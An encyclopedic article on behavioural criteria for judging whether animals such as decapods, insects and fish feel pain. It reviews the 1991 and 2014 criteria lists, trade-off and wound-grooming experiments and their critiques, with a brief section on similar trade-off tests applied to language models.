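# Behavioural criteria for animal pain beyond nociception

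## Nociception, felt pain and the lists of criteria

Behavioural criteria for animal pain are tests that researchers use to judge whether an animal feels pain or only reacts to injury. An animal cannot say that something hurts, and its flinch may be a reflex with no feeling behind it. Since the early 1990s, biologists and philosophers have therefore drawn up lists of other signs to look for, such as whether an animal tends a wound or will give up something it values to escape harm. Most of the argument now concerns fish, insects, cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, hermit crabs, lobsters, crayfish, prawns and shrimps). One of these lists helped to bring cephalopods and decapods under the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

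### Nociception, pain and sentience

A noxious stimulus is an event that damages tissue or threatens to, such as a burn, a crush, strong acid or an electric shock. Nociception is the detection and processing of such stimuli by a nervous system, usually through specialised nerve endings called nociceptors. It can happen without any feeling. For example, people with a completely severed spinal cord still bend the ankle in response to a shock to the foot, but feel no pain from it (Adamo, 2019, *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*).

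The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. Its 1994 definition also covered experiences that a person described in terms of damage, but no animal can give such a description. Sentience is broader than pain. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the capacity to have feelings, including good ones. The UK's environment department commissioned this review, referred to here as the LSE review, from the London School of Economics. An animal that feels pain is sentient, but a sentient animal may not feel pain, just as some people cannot feel pain but can feel pleasure.

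Pain has a sensory side and an affective side. The sensory side carries information about an injury, such as its location and severity. The affective side is the unpleasantness, which morphine is meant to relieve and which makes pain an ethical matter. Nobody can measure unpleasantness directly in an animal, so experimenters measure aversion, meaning whether the animal later avoids the place or action associated with the injury.

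Simple withdrawal cannot serve as a measure of pain. When a person touches a hot stove, the hand jerks back at once, and as Birch and colleagues point out, the pain arrives only after the hand has started to move, so it does not cause the withdrawal. A lobster that pulls away from a hot probe may be reacting in the same way, with or without pain afterwards. A reflex is not evidence against pain either, since in humans the two occur together.

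Brain activity is not a sure sign of felt pain either. Adamo describes recordings from patients with electrodes inside the skull who received laser pulses and moved as soon as they felt pain. The insula and the amygdala, which process noxious stimuli, became active more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movement. This suggests that the activity came before awareness.

The more distantly an animal is related to humans, the more the case that it feels pain depends on its behaviour. For other mammals, researchers can also use anatomy as evidence. All mammals have a neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the brain that is most closely linked to experience in humans. Birds have a structure with similar connections, but fish have nothing that closely resembles it. Invertebrates split from the human lineage more than 500 million years ago and lack even the basic vertebrate plan of forebrain,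 midbrain and hindbrain.

### The seven criteria of 1991

Smith and Boyd published an influential early list in 1991, the work of a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics. It has seven criteria, in brief:

1. nociceptors in useful positions, with nerve links to the lower central nervous system;
2. higher brain centres, especially something like the human cerebral cortex;
3. nerve pathways from the nociceptive system to those centres;
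4. receptors in the central nervous system for opioids, the family of substances that includes morphine;
5. analgesics, drugs that relieve pain in humans, change the animal's response to stimuli that would hurt a person;
6. the animal responds to such stimuli much as a person would, so as to avoid or limit damage;
7. the response persists, the animal is unwilling to undergo the procedure again, and it can learn to associate harmless events with harmful ones.

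A panel of the European Food Safety Authority applied these criteria in 2005, in a report that shaped the European Union's 2010 directive on laboratory animals. The panel recommended protecting decapods, but the directive left them out.

Birch and colleagues argue that the list is too narrow where it mentions opioids, because an invertebrate might dampen unpleasant states with a quite different chemical. They also argue that its behavioural items are too easy to meet. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is a reflex, but it satisfies the sixth item because it is a human response that limits damage. Sensitisation, a heightened reaction to later stimuli after an earlier one, can produce the persistence described in the seventh, and it occurs even in jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system.

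Sensitisation can also last a long time. Walters (2018), in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, reviews decades of work on the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which a single shock heightens withdrawal reflexes for hours and a series of spaced shocks does so for days or weeks. Experimenters have reproduced part of this effect in a dish. When they grew the slug's nociceptors together with the motor neurons that drive withdrawal and repeatedly applied the signalling chemical serotonin, the connections between the cells strengthened for a day or more. A long-lasting change in response is therefore weak evidence of felt pain by itself, and the kind of change matters more than how long it lasts.

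### The seventeen criteria of 2014

In *Defining and assessing animal pain* (2014), Lynne Sneddon, Robert Elwood, Shelley Adamo and Matthew Leach tried to write criteria for vertebrates and invertebrates together. Sneddon works on fish, Elwood on crustaceans and Adamo on insects. They start from two key concepts. The first is that a noxious event should affect the animal's nerves, body and behaviour differently from a harmless event, and should change what it does afterwards, through protective responses and through learning to avoid the source. The second is that the event should change the animal's motivation, so that it makes different decisions afterwards. Signs of this might include a conditioned place preference (a learned liking for a place where the animal got relief), self-dosing with an analgesic, accepting a disadvantage to get an analgesic or avoid the stimulus, or poorer performance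 at whatever else the animal is doing.

Seventeen criteria spell out these concepts. In the commentary *Defining pain and painful sentience in animals*, Walters (2018) sorted sixteen of them into the groups below. The remaining one, accepting a disadvantage to obtain an analgesic, fits best with the other drug criteria.

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Detecting harm and reacting to it | Nociceptors; physiological responses; behaviour that departs from the norm |
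| Wiring | Pathways to the central nervous system; processing in the brain |
| Protection and recovery | Moving away from the stimulus; protective behaviour; responses that take priority over other stimuli; rubbing, limping or guarding |
| Drugs | Receptors for analgesics; responses that analgesics reduce; self-administration of analgesics; paying a cost to obtain analgesics |
| Motivation and choice | Altered choices or preferences; relief learning; paying a cost to avoid the stimulus; trade-offs with other requirements |

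Relief learning is learning that a cue signals the end of a noxious stimulus. In a motivational trade-off, the animal weighs escaping a noxious stimulus against another need, such as food or shelter.

*Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (Passantino, Elwood and Coluccio, 2021) counted 14 of the 17 criteria as fulfilled in decapods. Nobody had reported an experiment on the other three: self-administration of analgesics, accepting a disadvantage to obtain them, and relief learning.

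The count is less impressive than it sounds, because a whole group gets credit for a criterion once a single species meets it. The 14 marks come from various crabs, prawns and crayfish, and no single species has earned them all. Several are easy to earn, as Walters's critique shows. The marks also differ between versions of the table. Walters's commentary lists mammals, birds and fish as accepting a disadvantage to obtain an analgesic, while the later 2021 paper lists mammals, birds and insects. The decapod entries are the same in both.

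Walters calls the 17 criteria "reasonable but not equally informative". Nociceptors, physiological responses and changed behaviour establish nociception, which nobody disputes. He gives little weight to the criteria about neural wiring, because even the simplest animals that physiologists have examined process noxious stimuli centrally. He also doubts that pain logically requires a central brain. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and he raises the possibility that each arm could feel pain independently. The drug criteria are circular, because a drug counts as an analgesic when people say it relieves their pain, so its status in a distant species is uncertain. Opioids can also be rewarding in themselves, so an uninjured animal may take them.

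He considers the motivational criteria the strongest because they concern aversion, the closest measurable thing to unpleasantness. But itch and illness are also unpleasant and cause avoidance, so he wants experimenters to link the aversive state to an injury, the threat of one, or demonstrated nociceptor firing.

### "Beyond a reasonable doubt" and "consistent with pain"

In the abstract of their 2014 paper, Sneddon and colleagues write that their criteria "demonstrate, beyond a reasonable doubt, whether animals of a given species experience pain". Later writing on crustaceans is much more cautious. Passantino and colleagues accept that proof beyond all doubt is impossible for any species, and describe the decapod results as consistent with the idea of pain. Birch and colleagues say that nobody can establish invertebrate sentience beyond reasonable doubt, and that this standard is too demanding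 when an animal's welfare may be at stake.

The cautious phrase is older than the bold one. Elwood recalls in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025) that it appeared in a 2008 paper on an experiment with prawns. He complains that critics such as Ben Diggles and James Rose accuse researchers of claiming proof when the researchers have repeatedly disclaimed it. He has a point about the experimental papers, but the 2014 abstract, which carries his name, contains wording that the critics could quote.

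A result described as "consistent with pain" may be just as consistent with its absence. It is evidence of pain only to the extent that it is more likely in an animal that feels pain than in one that does not. Counting the criteria an animal meets does not make that comparison.

### Elwood's criteria from the function of pain

One way to choose better criteria is to ask what pain does that a reflex cannot. Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, reasons as follows. A reflex already takes the body out of immediate danger. If pain evolved on top of it, pain must earn its keep later, by helping the wound to heal and by keeping the animal away from the same harm in future. Evidence of pain should therefore lie in behaviour that serves long-term protection and recovery. He lists six kinds:

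- swift avoidance learning, including learned preferences for analgesics or local anaesthetics;
- anxiety and an aversion to risk;
- long-term changes in behaviour that associative learning does not easily explain;
- trade-offs between avoiding the noxious stimulus and other needs;
- activity aimed at the damaged spot, such as rubbing, and reduced use of a damaged limb;
- autotomy, the casting off of an injured limb.

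Nociceptors, brain regions and stress hormones become secondary, because they are the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Sometimes the behaviour makes a separate anatomical test unnecessary. Hermit crabs leave a poor shell at a weaker shock than a good one, so some part of the crab's nervous system must combine information about the shock and the shell, whatever its anatomy. Elwood does not score the criteria, because researchers disagree on how much weight each should have.

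This is an improvement on a long unweighted list, and it allows the idea to be proved wrong. Elwood says, for instance, that if an animal needs many trials to learn to avoid a harm, there is good reason to suspect that pain is not involved. Some of the six are less secure than others. He concedes that autotomy may turn out to be a reflex, since it is not yet clear whether the animal's other needs can alter it.

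A larger difficulty is that the argument identifies the functions pain would serve and looks for them in animals, but does not show that only feeling could serve them. Elwood once defined pain, for experimental purposes, as a non-reflexive response to a noxious stimulus that alters future behaviour. Many crustaceans meet that definition, but it leaves open whether the response hurts, and his 2023 paper explicitly sets aside the role of consciousness.

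### The objection from brain structure

Some critics think anatomy alone can rule out pain, whatever an animal's behaviour. Brian Key and James Rose have argued that fish cannot feel pain because they lack the cortex that human pain depends on, and the same reasoning excludes every invertebrate. Key appeals to the principle that structure determines function.

Elwood replies that very different structures can serve the same function. Humans, octopuses and crabs can all see, though their brains look nothing alike. Birch and colleagues likewise note that octopuses can see even though their eyes are organised very differently from those of mammals. The cortex argument would also rule out pain in more animals than most people would accept. Birds have no layered cortex, and reptiles have one with three layers where mammals have six. Mason and Lavery (2022), who are unsure that fish feel anything,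 add in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that even if a brain with some property is enough for consciousness, we can't infer from this whether a brain with 90 or 80 per cent of that property is conscious.

The comparison with eyes refutes the argument that an animal without a cortex cannot feel pain. It does not show that any such animal does feel pain, because we can check that an octopus sees by testing how it uses what it sees, and there is no agreed test of that kind for pain. The comparison is also less effective against Adamo's objection, which is about function. She accepts that other animals might produce pain with other structures, but doubts that insects do, because none of their structures seems to join sensation with emotion, memory and cognition, which she considers necessary. Two centres in the insect brain, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, process noxious stimuli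 but have no direct connection with each other. A honeybee's mushroom bodies contain up to 170,000 internal neurons but only a few hundred that carry signals out. She grants that the two centres are linked indirectly and that one region connected to both is poorly understood, so the apparent lack of integration may partly reflect incomplete knowledge of the insect brain.

### Criteria that unconscious systems also meet

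The other general objection concerns the behavioural tests rather than anatomy. A test cannot show that an animal feels pain if a system that feels nothing can pass it. Mason and Lavery looked for such systems and chose four: plants and protozoa; spinal cords cut off from the brain; decerebrate mammals and birds, which have lost the cerebrum; and humans who are unaware of a stimulus, for example because they are asleep or because it passed too quickly to notice. They call responses that these subjects can produce "red herrings".

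Many responses that seem to indicate felt pain are misleading evidence of it. Decerebrate rats cry out when injured and lick or bite the wound, then return to rest or ordinary grooming as soon as the stimulus stops. Morphine weakens the tail-withdrawal reflex in rats with severed spinal cords. Mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched, reacts less to a lit match after being sprayed with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Rats with severed spinal cords learn to hold up a hind leg to avoid shocks to the foot, and after learning this with one leg, they learn it faster with the other. Former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing.

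These findings make several of the 2014 criteria much weaker evidence of felt pain, namely moving away from a stimulus, protective behaviour and responses that analgesics reduce. Attention to a wound and self-administration need more careful interpretation than the list suggests. Trade-offs are also somewhat weaker evidence, because a hungry decerebrate rat swallows more sugar solution than a full one, so a response can shift with the animal's needs without showing felt pain. Mason and Lavery consider two criteria more promising: learning an arbitrary new action for the sake of its result, and performing tasks that rely on working memory. Decerebrate rats failed to learn to climb onto a platform to get out of a tank of water, while rats that had lost only the cortex succeeded.

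One reply to this argument is that it assumes a decerebrate rat feels nothing, which Mason and Lavery acknowledge some researchers dispute. Another is that a red herring shows only that a response is possible without feeling. An intact animal may still respond that way because it is in pain, as people do. The red herrings also come from very different subjects, including plants, which do not learn to change an action because of its result, and severed spinal cords, which do not produce cries. If an animal did all these things and also made flexible choices, its behaviour would be harder to explain without feeling than any single response on the list. Mason and Lavery are unconvinced by the evidence for pain in fish but favour protecting fish as a precaution.

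Adamo makes a similar objection using machines as examples. Her doubts carry particular weight because she helped to write the 2014 criteria, and insects meet eight or nine of the 17, depending on which printed version of the table is used. She had examined the question in *Do insects feel pain?* (2016), drawing on philosophy, neurobiology, robotics and evolution, and she concluded in her 2019 paper that insects are unlikely to feel pain. She writes that their response to damage is "far more complex than a reflex", but robots can respond in complex ways too. One robot, programmed with the goals of feeding and survival, made a trade-off by any behavioural description when it took only high-quality food if it detected signs of an artificial predator and accepted poorer food if it did not. Characters in the video game *Fallout 4* also limp and guard their wounds.

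The resemblance may be weak evidence of how an evolved nervous system produces the same behaviour, because engineers and game designers built these systems to behave as if hurt. But Adamo also argues that if a circuit without feeling can produce the behaviour using fewer resources, natural selection should favour it. On its own, that reasoning would also apply to humans, who plainly do feel pain. It is limited to insects because extra neurons are a much greater burden for a tiny brain. A fruit fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons, so even 100 extra ones for feeling pain would enlarge it by 0.1 per cent, and each added neuron is proportionately about a million times as great a burden for a fly as for a person. Adamo acknowledges that nobody knows how many neurons a faint pain would take, or whether neurons already used for other work could produce it. She adds that any brain will look deficient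 when the human one is the standard.

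## Experiments on trade-offs in hermit crabs and shore crabs

Elwood's rationale for trade-off experiments is that a reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs. If an animal tolerates a stronger shock when escape would mean losing a good home, or when it can smell a predator outside, then whether it leaves depends on more than a reflex.

Hermit crabs suit trade-off experiments because an experimenter can change what a crab stands to lose by changing its shell. The crabs live in empty snail shells, prefer the shells of some species to those of others, and will swap a poor shell for a better one.

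### Shocks inside good and poor shells

In 2009, Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood published a trade-off experiment from Elwood's laboratory at Queen's University Belfast. They tested hermit crabs (*Pagurus bernhardus*) in *Littorina* shells, which the crabs prefer, and in *Gibbula* shells, which they like much less. Wires inside each shell delivered shocks to the crab's abdomen at intervals, starting weak and slowly getting stronger.

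A crab's first visible response was a flinch, in which it drew back or bent its body towards the ground with its limbs pulled in. Shell type did not affect the voltage at which crabs flinched, so Appel and Elwood treated the flinch as a reflex and drew no conclusion about pain from it. However, crabs abandoned *Gibbula* shells at a lower mean voltage (15.0 volts) than *Littorina* shells (17.7 volts). Some crabs later returned to their shells, and those returning to a *Littorina* shell probed its opening less before climbing in, which fits the assumption that they preferred *Littorina* shells.

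The evidence for this difference is weak because its statistical significance depends on the choice of test. Appel and Elwood reported P = 0.0465, meaning that if shell type had no effect, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would still occur by chance in about one experiment in twenty. They used a one-tailed test, which ignores differences in the opposite direction. Birch and colleagues point out that the more usual two-tailed test gives P = 0.093, which researchers would not normally call significant. A one-tailed test is defensible here, since the hypothesis predicted which shells the crabs would hold on to for longer.

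A companion experiment in Elwood and Appel (2009), *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, kept the voltage constant, giving crabs ten shocks of 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Four of the 33 crabs in *Littorina* shells left their shells (12 per cent), compared with 8 of the 22 in *Gibbula* shells (36 per cent). The counts give the reported P-value of 0.047 on a two-tailed test, so the complaint about one-tailed testing does not apply. But the numbers are small, and if one fewer crab had left a *Gibbula* shell, P would have been about 0.09.

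Both experiments also share a possible flaw, which Magee and Elwood (2016) acknowledged in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*. The two kinds of shell differ in shape, so the wires may have pressed more closely against the abdomen in *Gibbula* shells and given a stronger shock at the same voltage. If so, crabs in *Gibbula* shells should also have flinched at a lower voltage. Appel and Elwood found no such difference, though it could have been too small to detect.

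### Behaviour after the shocks

Most crabs in the constant-voltage experiment stayed in their shells, and Elwood and Appel tested whether the shocks affected these crabs later. Twenty seconds after the last shock, they offered the crabs a new, empty shell. Crabs that had received shocks were more likely than those that had not to approach the new shell and move in. They also reached it sooner, examined it for less time and probed the opening with their claws fewer times.

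In *Gender differences, responsiveness and memory of a potentially painful event*, Appel and Elwood (2009) lengthened the delay between the shocks and the offer of a new shell to 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours or 24 hours. Even after a day, shocked crabs were more likely than unshocked crabs to approach the new shell, and they probed it less before moving in. Females were more likely than males to leave their original shells during the shocks, and they left after fewer shocks.

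A day after being shocked in their shells, the crabs were quicker to accept new ones. A reflex to the shock could not produce a change a day later. Elwood also rules out associative learning, because the crabs had no earlier chance to change shells after a shock. He concludes that they now valued their old shells less. A general state of alarm could also make a crab hasty, and sensitisation in sea slugs can last just as long. The quicker acceptance of new shells supports Elwood's interpretation, because only a new shell would replace the one in which the crabs had been shocked. Offering some of the crabs food instead would show whether the change was specific to shells.

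The same follow-up provides the best evidence that hermit crabs attend to the part of the body that received the shock. Of 61 crabs that left their shells, 31 groomed the abdomen, compared with only one crab in each of the other two experiments. The researchers suggested that the later shock procedure was more effective. Birch and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture but accept the grooming as a credible observation.

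### The odour of a predator

Magee and Elwood avoided the problem of shell shape by varying the danger outside the shell. They again gave the crabs shocks of rising voltage, in water that carried the odour of a shore crab (a predator), the odour of a mussel (a possible food), or no odour. A crab that weighs one danger against another should tolerate stronger shocks when leaving its shell would expose it to a predator.

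Crabs that smelled a predator were less likely to leave their shells, even when the shocks reached 25 volts, and the statistical evidence for this is convincing. But odour made no difference to the voltage at which crabs left. Undiluted mussel odour also kept crabs in their shells.

The most reluctant crabs may have been left out of the voltage comparison, since a crab that never leaves its shell has no leaving voltage. That would shrink any difference between the groups and could explain the result. The mussel result is harder to explain, since a crab that is weighing risks has no obvious reason to stay in its shell because it smells food. Any strong odour might make crabs less likely to leave. Elwood's later history of the field presents the experiment as showing a trade-off with predator avoidance and omits the effect of the concentrated mussel odour.

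Birch and colleagues accepted that odour affects whether hermit crabs leave their shells. They were not convinced that the crabs had weighed shock against predation, partly because of the mussel odour and partly because a stronger odour did not lead crabs to tolerate a higher voltage. Their confidence that hermit crabs and their close relatives make motivational trade-offs was medium, the level they use when they have concerns about the reliability of the evidence. Their confidence on this criterion was lower for all other decapods.

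A medium rating seems fair. The shell experiments address the right question, but their results are marginal, and the clear result in the odour experiment may have nothing to do with predators.

### Bright light and a shelter that gives shocks

In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood (2024) tested the shore crab *Carcinus maenas*, which hides under rocks by day. They ran the experiment in 2008 but published it only after the LSE review, so the review could not consider it.

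Each crab started in the lit part of a small tank with a dark shelter at one end. The light was either dim (180 lux) or bright (2,060 lux). Wires around the crab's hind legs delivered a single shock of 6 or 12 volts whenever it entered the shelter, while control crabs received none. The experiment used 60 crabs, ten for each combination of light and shock level, and each crab had 20 two-minute trials.

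In the first trial, before any crab had experienced the shock, 57 of the 60 entered the shelter. Over the whole experiment, crabs entered less often when the voltage was higher and more often when the light was bright (P < 0.0001 for each effect). Both effects were still present in the last five trials.

This experiment avoids several criticisms of the hermit crab work. Every crab faced the same shelter and had its wires in the same place, so a difference in shape cannot explain the result. The main effects are also far too strong to depend on the choice of statistical test. Each crab had to decide before the shock arrived, using what it remembered from earlier trials, so bright light cannot simply have dulled its reaction to the shock.

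It is less clear that the crabs weighed the shock against the light. In their abstract, Barr and Elwood write that shelter use fell most when the shock was strong and the light was dim. But in their analysis of all 20 trials, crabs in dim light seldom entered the shelter whatever the voltage, and voltage affected shelter use mainly in bright light. In the last five trials, the effect of voltage did not differ significantly between the two light levels. Crabs in dim light also used the shelter less and less even when they received no shocks. Barr and Elwood suggest that being lifted out of the shelter by an experimenter at the end of a trial may have put them off.

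The closest match to the hermit crab experiments would be a shore crab leaving its shelter after a shock. Four of 30 crabs left their shelter in dim light and two of 30 did in bright light. The difference was not significant, but too few crabs left to settle whether light affects leaving.

Crabs in bright light accepted more shocks to reach the shelter, as the trade-off account predicts. But two separate influences could add up to the same result, with the light driving the crab towards the shelter and its memory of the shock keeping it away.

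### The nematode objection and the common currency

An animal needs only a simple nervous system to add up two influences. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet its behaviour meets a loose definition of a trade-off. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes experiments in which a harmful barrier of copper or fructose separated worms from diacetyl, an odour that usually signals food. The worms were more likely to cross when the odour was stronger and the barrier weaker, and after a few hours without food.

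In the worm, one pair of neurons (AWA) detects diacetyl and promotes moving forward, while another pair (ASH) detects fructose and promotes backing away. The signals meet in a neuron further along, and the worm moves according to their weighted sum. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop strengthens the danger signal from ASH. Hunger suppresses this loop, so a hungry worm reacts less to the same amount of fructose. The circuit combines attraction and aversion without needing any representation of food or the worm's surroundings.

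Birch and colleagues used the same worm in 2021 to explain why they discounted other evidence. In one experiment, hungry cuttlefish needed a stronger imitation of an approaching predator than well-fed ones did before they tried to escape, at least at the lowest intensity. The cuttlefish may have been weighing food against danger, but hunger may simply have made them worse at detecting danger. In another experiment, crayfish avoided bright places more after electric shocks, but stress may have made them more sensitive to threat.

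For this reason, the review's criterion requires signs of a common currency, a single internal scale on which an animal can compare unlike things such as a shock and a meal. The idea comes from Michel Cabanac, who argued that pleasure and displeasure provide this scale. He and Marta Balasko made thirsty rats go through a tunnel to reach a drink, and varied the tunnel's temperature and the drink's sweetness. The rats drank steadily more as the tunnel got warmer and the drink sweeter. The pattern was regular enough for the researchers to predict how much a rat would drink at an untested combination. If the rats had simply lost interest in sweetness below some temperature, their drinking would have dropped suddenly.

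Birch and colleagues would like to see an experiment on cuttlefish that holds the animal's hunger, the threat and the strength of the signal constant, and varies only the quality of the reward. If the animal then accepted more danger for better food, hunger dulling its senses could not explain the change. The strength of the signal has to stay constant because even the worms cross a barrier more readily for a stronger odour.

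The hermit crab shell experiments are close to this design, since they varied the shell and applied the same shocks. However, changing the shell may also have changed the shock the crab received. An experimenter could avoid this problem by using shells of one species that differ only in colour, which hermit crabs take into account because it affects their camouflage.

Matilda Gibbons and colleagues have already varied the reward in a test on bumblebees, which chose between feeders at room temperature and feeders on an unpleasantly hot surface. When all the feeders held equally sweet sugar solution, the bees overwhelmingly avoided the heat. When the hot feeders held much sweeter solution, most bees tolerated the heat, and at intermediate differences their choices were more evenly split. The bees chose where to land before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so they must have relied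 on memory or learned associations. The pattern was the same when the feeders were empty, although only ten bees were tested this way.

Even if an animal clearly uses a common currency to make trade-offs, it may not feel anything. Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce trade-offs, only four of which involve feeling. For example, an animal might learn to avoid hot feeders because the heat felt bad, or because an unconscious signal had the same effect on its learning. Vision researchers can compare what people do with and without awareness of a stimulus, but Brown and Birch know of no similar work on whether people can make trade-offs just as well without conscious feeling.

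Felt pain might also make an animal worse at trade-offs. People in pain do less well on tasks that need attention, and they give too much weight to stopping their current pain, even compared with future pain. Even if hunger simply inhibits an animal's response to injury, the animal may still be able to feel pain. Barr and Elwood cite research in which an injection mimicked gout in chickens' ankles. Birds that had gone 16 hours without food fed for a long time and almost stopped showing signs of pain, but few people would conclude from this that chickens never feel pain.

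Brown and Birch conclude that the trade-offs found in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees provide some evidence of sentience, but are far from conclusive. They place hermit crabs well above nematodes because the crabs judge a shell by its fit, weight, size and colour, and can use sight, touch and memory to do so. This is good reason to think that hermit crabs make complicated decisions about shells. The evidence that they weigh the shock in the same decision is still only the marginal difference between *Littorina* and *Gibbula* shells.

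### Trade-offs in language models

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street, Birch and colleagues (2024) applied the trade-off test to language models. They asked nine models to win points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and told them that choosing 3 would also cause pain or that choosing 2 would also bring pleasure, at various intensities. Four models switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure passed a certain level, while others avoided even mild pain. Keeling and colleagues did not infer sentience from this, because the inference in animals assumes a living, evolved body with a nervous system, whereas the models only read a description of pain and may have been imitating how people write about it. They concluded that language models deserve further investigation but are not yet candidates for sentience. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck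 (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes such as shutdown, deletion and free time. Across 48 combinations of model and outcome, they found meaningfully coherent preferences in only five and no detectable trade-off in 26. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found a direction in the internal activity of one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, that separated pain from pleasure. Pushing the activity along that direction shifted the model's choice, which shows that the direction can influence decisions but not that the model feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) notes that existing studies have not directly tested whether models try to change such internal states in themselves. It proposes a "painkiller test", in which a model could press buttons that alter its own activity, much as an animal in severe pain will work harder to get a painkiller.

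## Experiments on wound-directed behaviour and pain-relieving drugs

Wound-directed behaviour means rubbing, grooming, guarding or sparing an injured part of the body. Researchers treat it as a possible sign of pain because it seems to require more than a withdrawal reflex. If an animal grooms the antenna that an experimenter burned and ignores the other one, its nervous system must register where the damage is and guide a limb to that spot. General alarm would not explain why the animal favours one antenna. Rubbing a sore spot also eases pain in humans, so an animal in pain would have a motive to rub its wound.

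### The wiping reflex in frogs

Frogs can find an irritated spot without their brains. In *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper* (1858), Paton describes removing a frog's brain and then touching the frog with a needle. When he touched the right side of its lower back, the frog raised its right hind foot and passed its toes over the spot. It used its left foot for the left side, and reached forward when he touched a shoulder.

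Sergio and Ostry (1993), in *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping*, measured the wiping reflex in bullfrogs after cutting the spinal cord just behind the head. They put tiny pieces of acid-soaked paper at eight positions on the back. The further forward the paper lay, the further forward the frog placed its foot. The frogs did not adjust the foot's position for the paper's distance from the midline, but they still removed the paper by using a different part of the foot. In earlier work that Sergio and Ostry cite, frogs with severed spinal cords wiped an irritant off a spot on the foreleg even when the foreleg was in a new position. The spinal cord must therefore combine information about the irritant with information about the frog's posture. *Spinal circuits encode a map of the trunk to control skin twitches* (2026) describes something similar in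 mice, whose spinal circuits direct a twitch to the irritated patch of skin.

If a severed spinal cord feels nothing, directing movements at a wound is not enough to show that an animal feels pain. Wound care that changes with the animal's circumstances would be stronger evidence. For example, an animal might guard a wound only when a rival is near, stop grooming it to escape a predator, or find a new way to reach it when something blocks the usual movement. The frog's wiping reflex adapts to position but follows a fixed routine. Sergio and Ostry found that the joints moved in the same order in every wipe of the back. Long-lasting grooming is weaker evidence, because a chemical that stays on the skin can keep triggering a reflex.

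### Acid and alkali on the antennae of prawns

Stuart Barr, Robert Elwood and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind on a decapod in *Nociception or pain in a decapod crustacean?* (2008). Elwood (2021) says in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* that it was modelled on a study in which rainbow trout with acid injected into their lips rubbed them against the gravel and the sides of the tank.

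Barr and colleagues brushed one antenna of each of 144 glass prawns (*Palaemon elegans*) with either seawater or benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, and watched the animal for five minutes. They then treated the same antenna with acetic acid, sodium hydroxide (caustic soda) or seawater, or pinched it with forceps, and watched for another five minutes.

Prawns with acid or alkali on an antenna repeatedly pulled it through the small pincers on their front legs and rubbed it against the side of the tank. They did both mainly to the treated antenna, and did less of both if it had first received the local anaesthetic benzocaine. Pinching an antenna also led to some rubbing, but benzocaine did not significantly reduce this.

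Benzocaine was noxious at first. About half of the prawns flicked their tails, an escape response, when the experimenters brushed it on, while none did so with seawater. The prawns then groomed the antenna treated with benzocaine. Elwood points out that local anaesthetics can also sting people before they numb. The benzocaine seemed to be working by the second treatment, because no prawn that had received it flicked its tail in response to the chemicals or the pinch.

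According to the abstract, reprinted in Practical Fishkeeping's *Prawns feel pain says research*, the results indicate "an awareness of the location of the noxious stimuli". The results show that the prawn's nervous system used information about location, but a spinal frog's nervous system also does this, so "awareness" goes further than the evidence.

### The failure to find grooming in other species

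Puri and Faulkes (2010), in *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, tried a similar experiment on red swamp crayfish, white shrimp and grass shrimp. They brushed one antenna with sodium hydroxide or hydrochloric acid and saw no grooming in any species. Benzocaine, which they tried only on the crayfish, produced none either. Across all the experiments they counted seven tail flips, which they attributed to handling. They also recorded from the nerves of crayfish antennae and found no neurons that responded reliably to the acid, the alkali or benzocaine, though the neurons still responded to touch.

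They suggested that Barr's prawns had just been cleaning themselves, since the prawns also groomed after receiving an anaesthetic. They concluded only that the evidence for nociception in crustaceans was still weak, not that crustaceans lack nociceptors or pain.

Elwood replies that this was not a true replication. Puri and Faulkes did not apply benzocaine before the noxious chemical, so they could not test whether it reduced the response. They also used hydrochloric acid instead of the acetic acid that both sides agree Barr used. Acetic acid is much more effective at provoking a response in earthworms. Elwood also objects to their sample sizes of 17 to 24 animals per test and their unpaired statistical tests.

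He is right about the missing benzocaine stage, but his other objections do not explain the result. Both teams used sodium hydroxide, so the choice of acid cannot explain why sodium hydroxide caused no grooming in Puri and Faulkes's experiment. The difference in sample size is also smaller than it looks, because Barr's 144 prawns were divided among eight combinations of treatments, an average of 18 each, while Puri and Faulkes had roughly 8 to 12 animals in each group. A small increase in grooming could go undetected in a group of that size, but if the treatment makes most animals groom, the group would probably show some grooming. The unpaired tests were appropriate because they compared movement in separate groups of animals.

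A difference between species is a better explanation. Puri and Faulkes used much higher concentrations on crayfish and white shrimp than Barr used on glass prawns, because weaker solutions had no visible effect in preliminary trials. Even the stronger solutions produced no grooming. If the species do differ, results from glass prawns may not hold for decapods in general.

### Wounds on eyes, claws, arms and antennae

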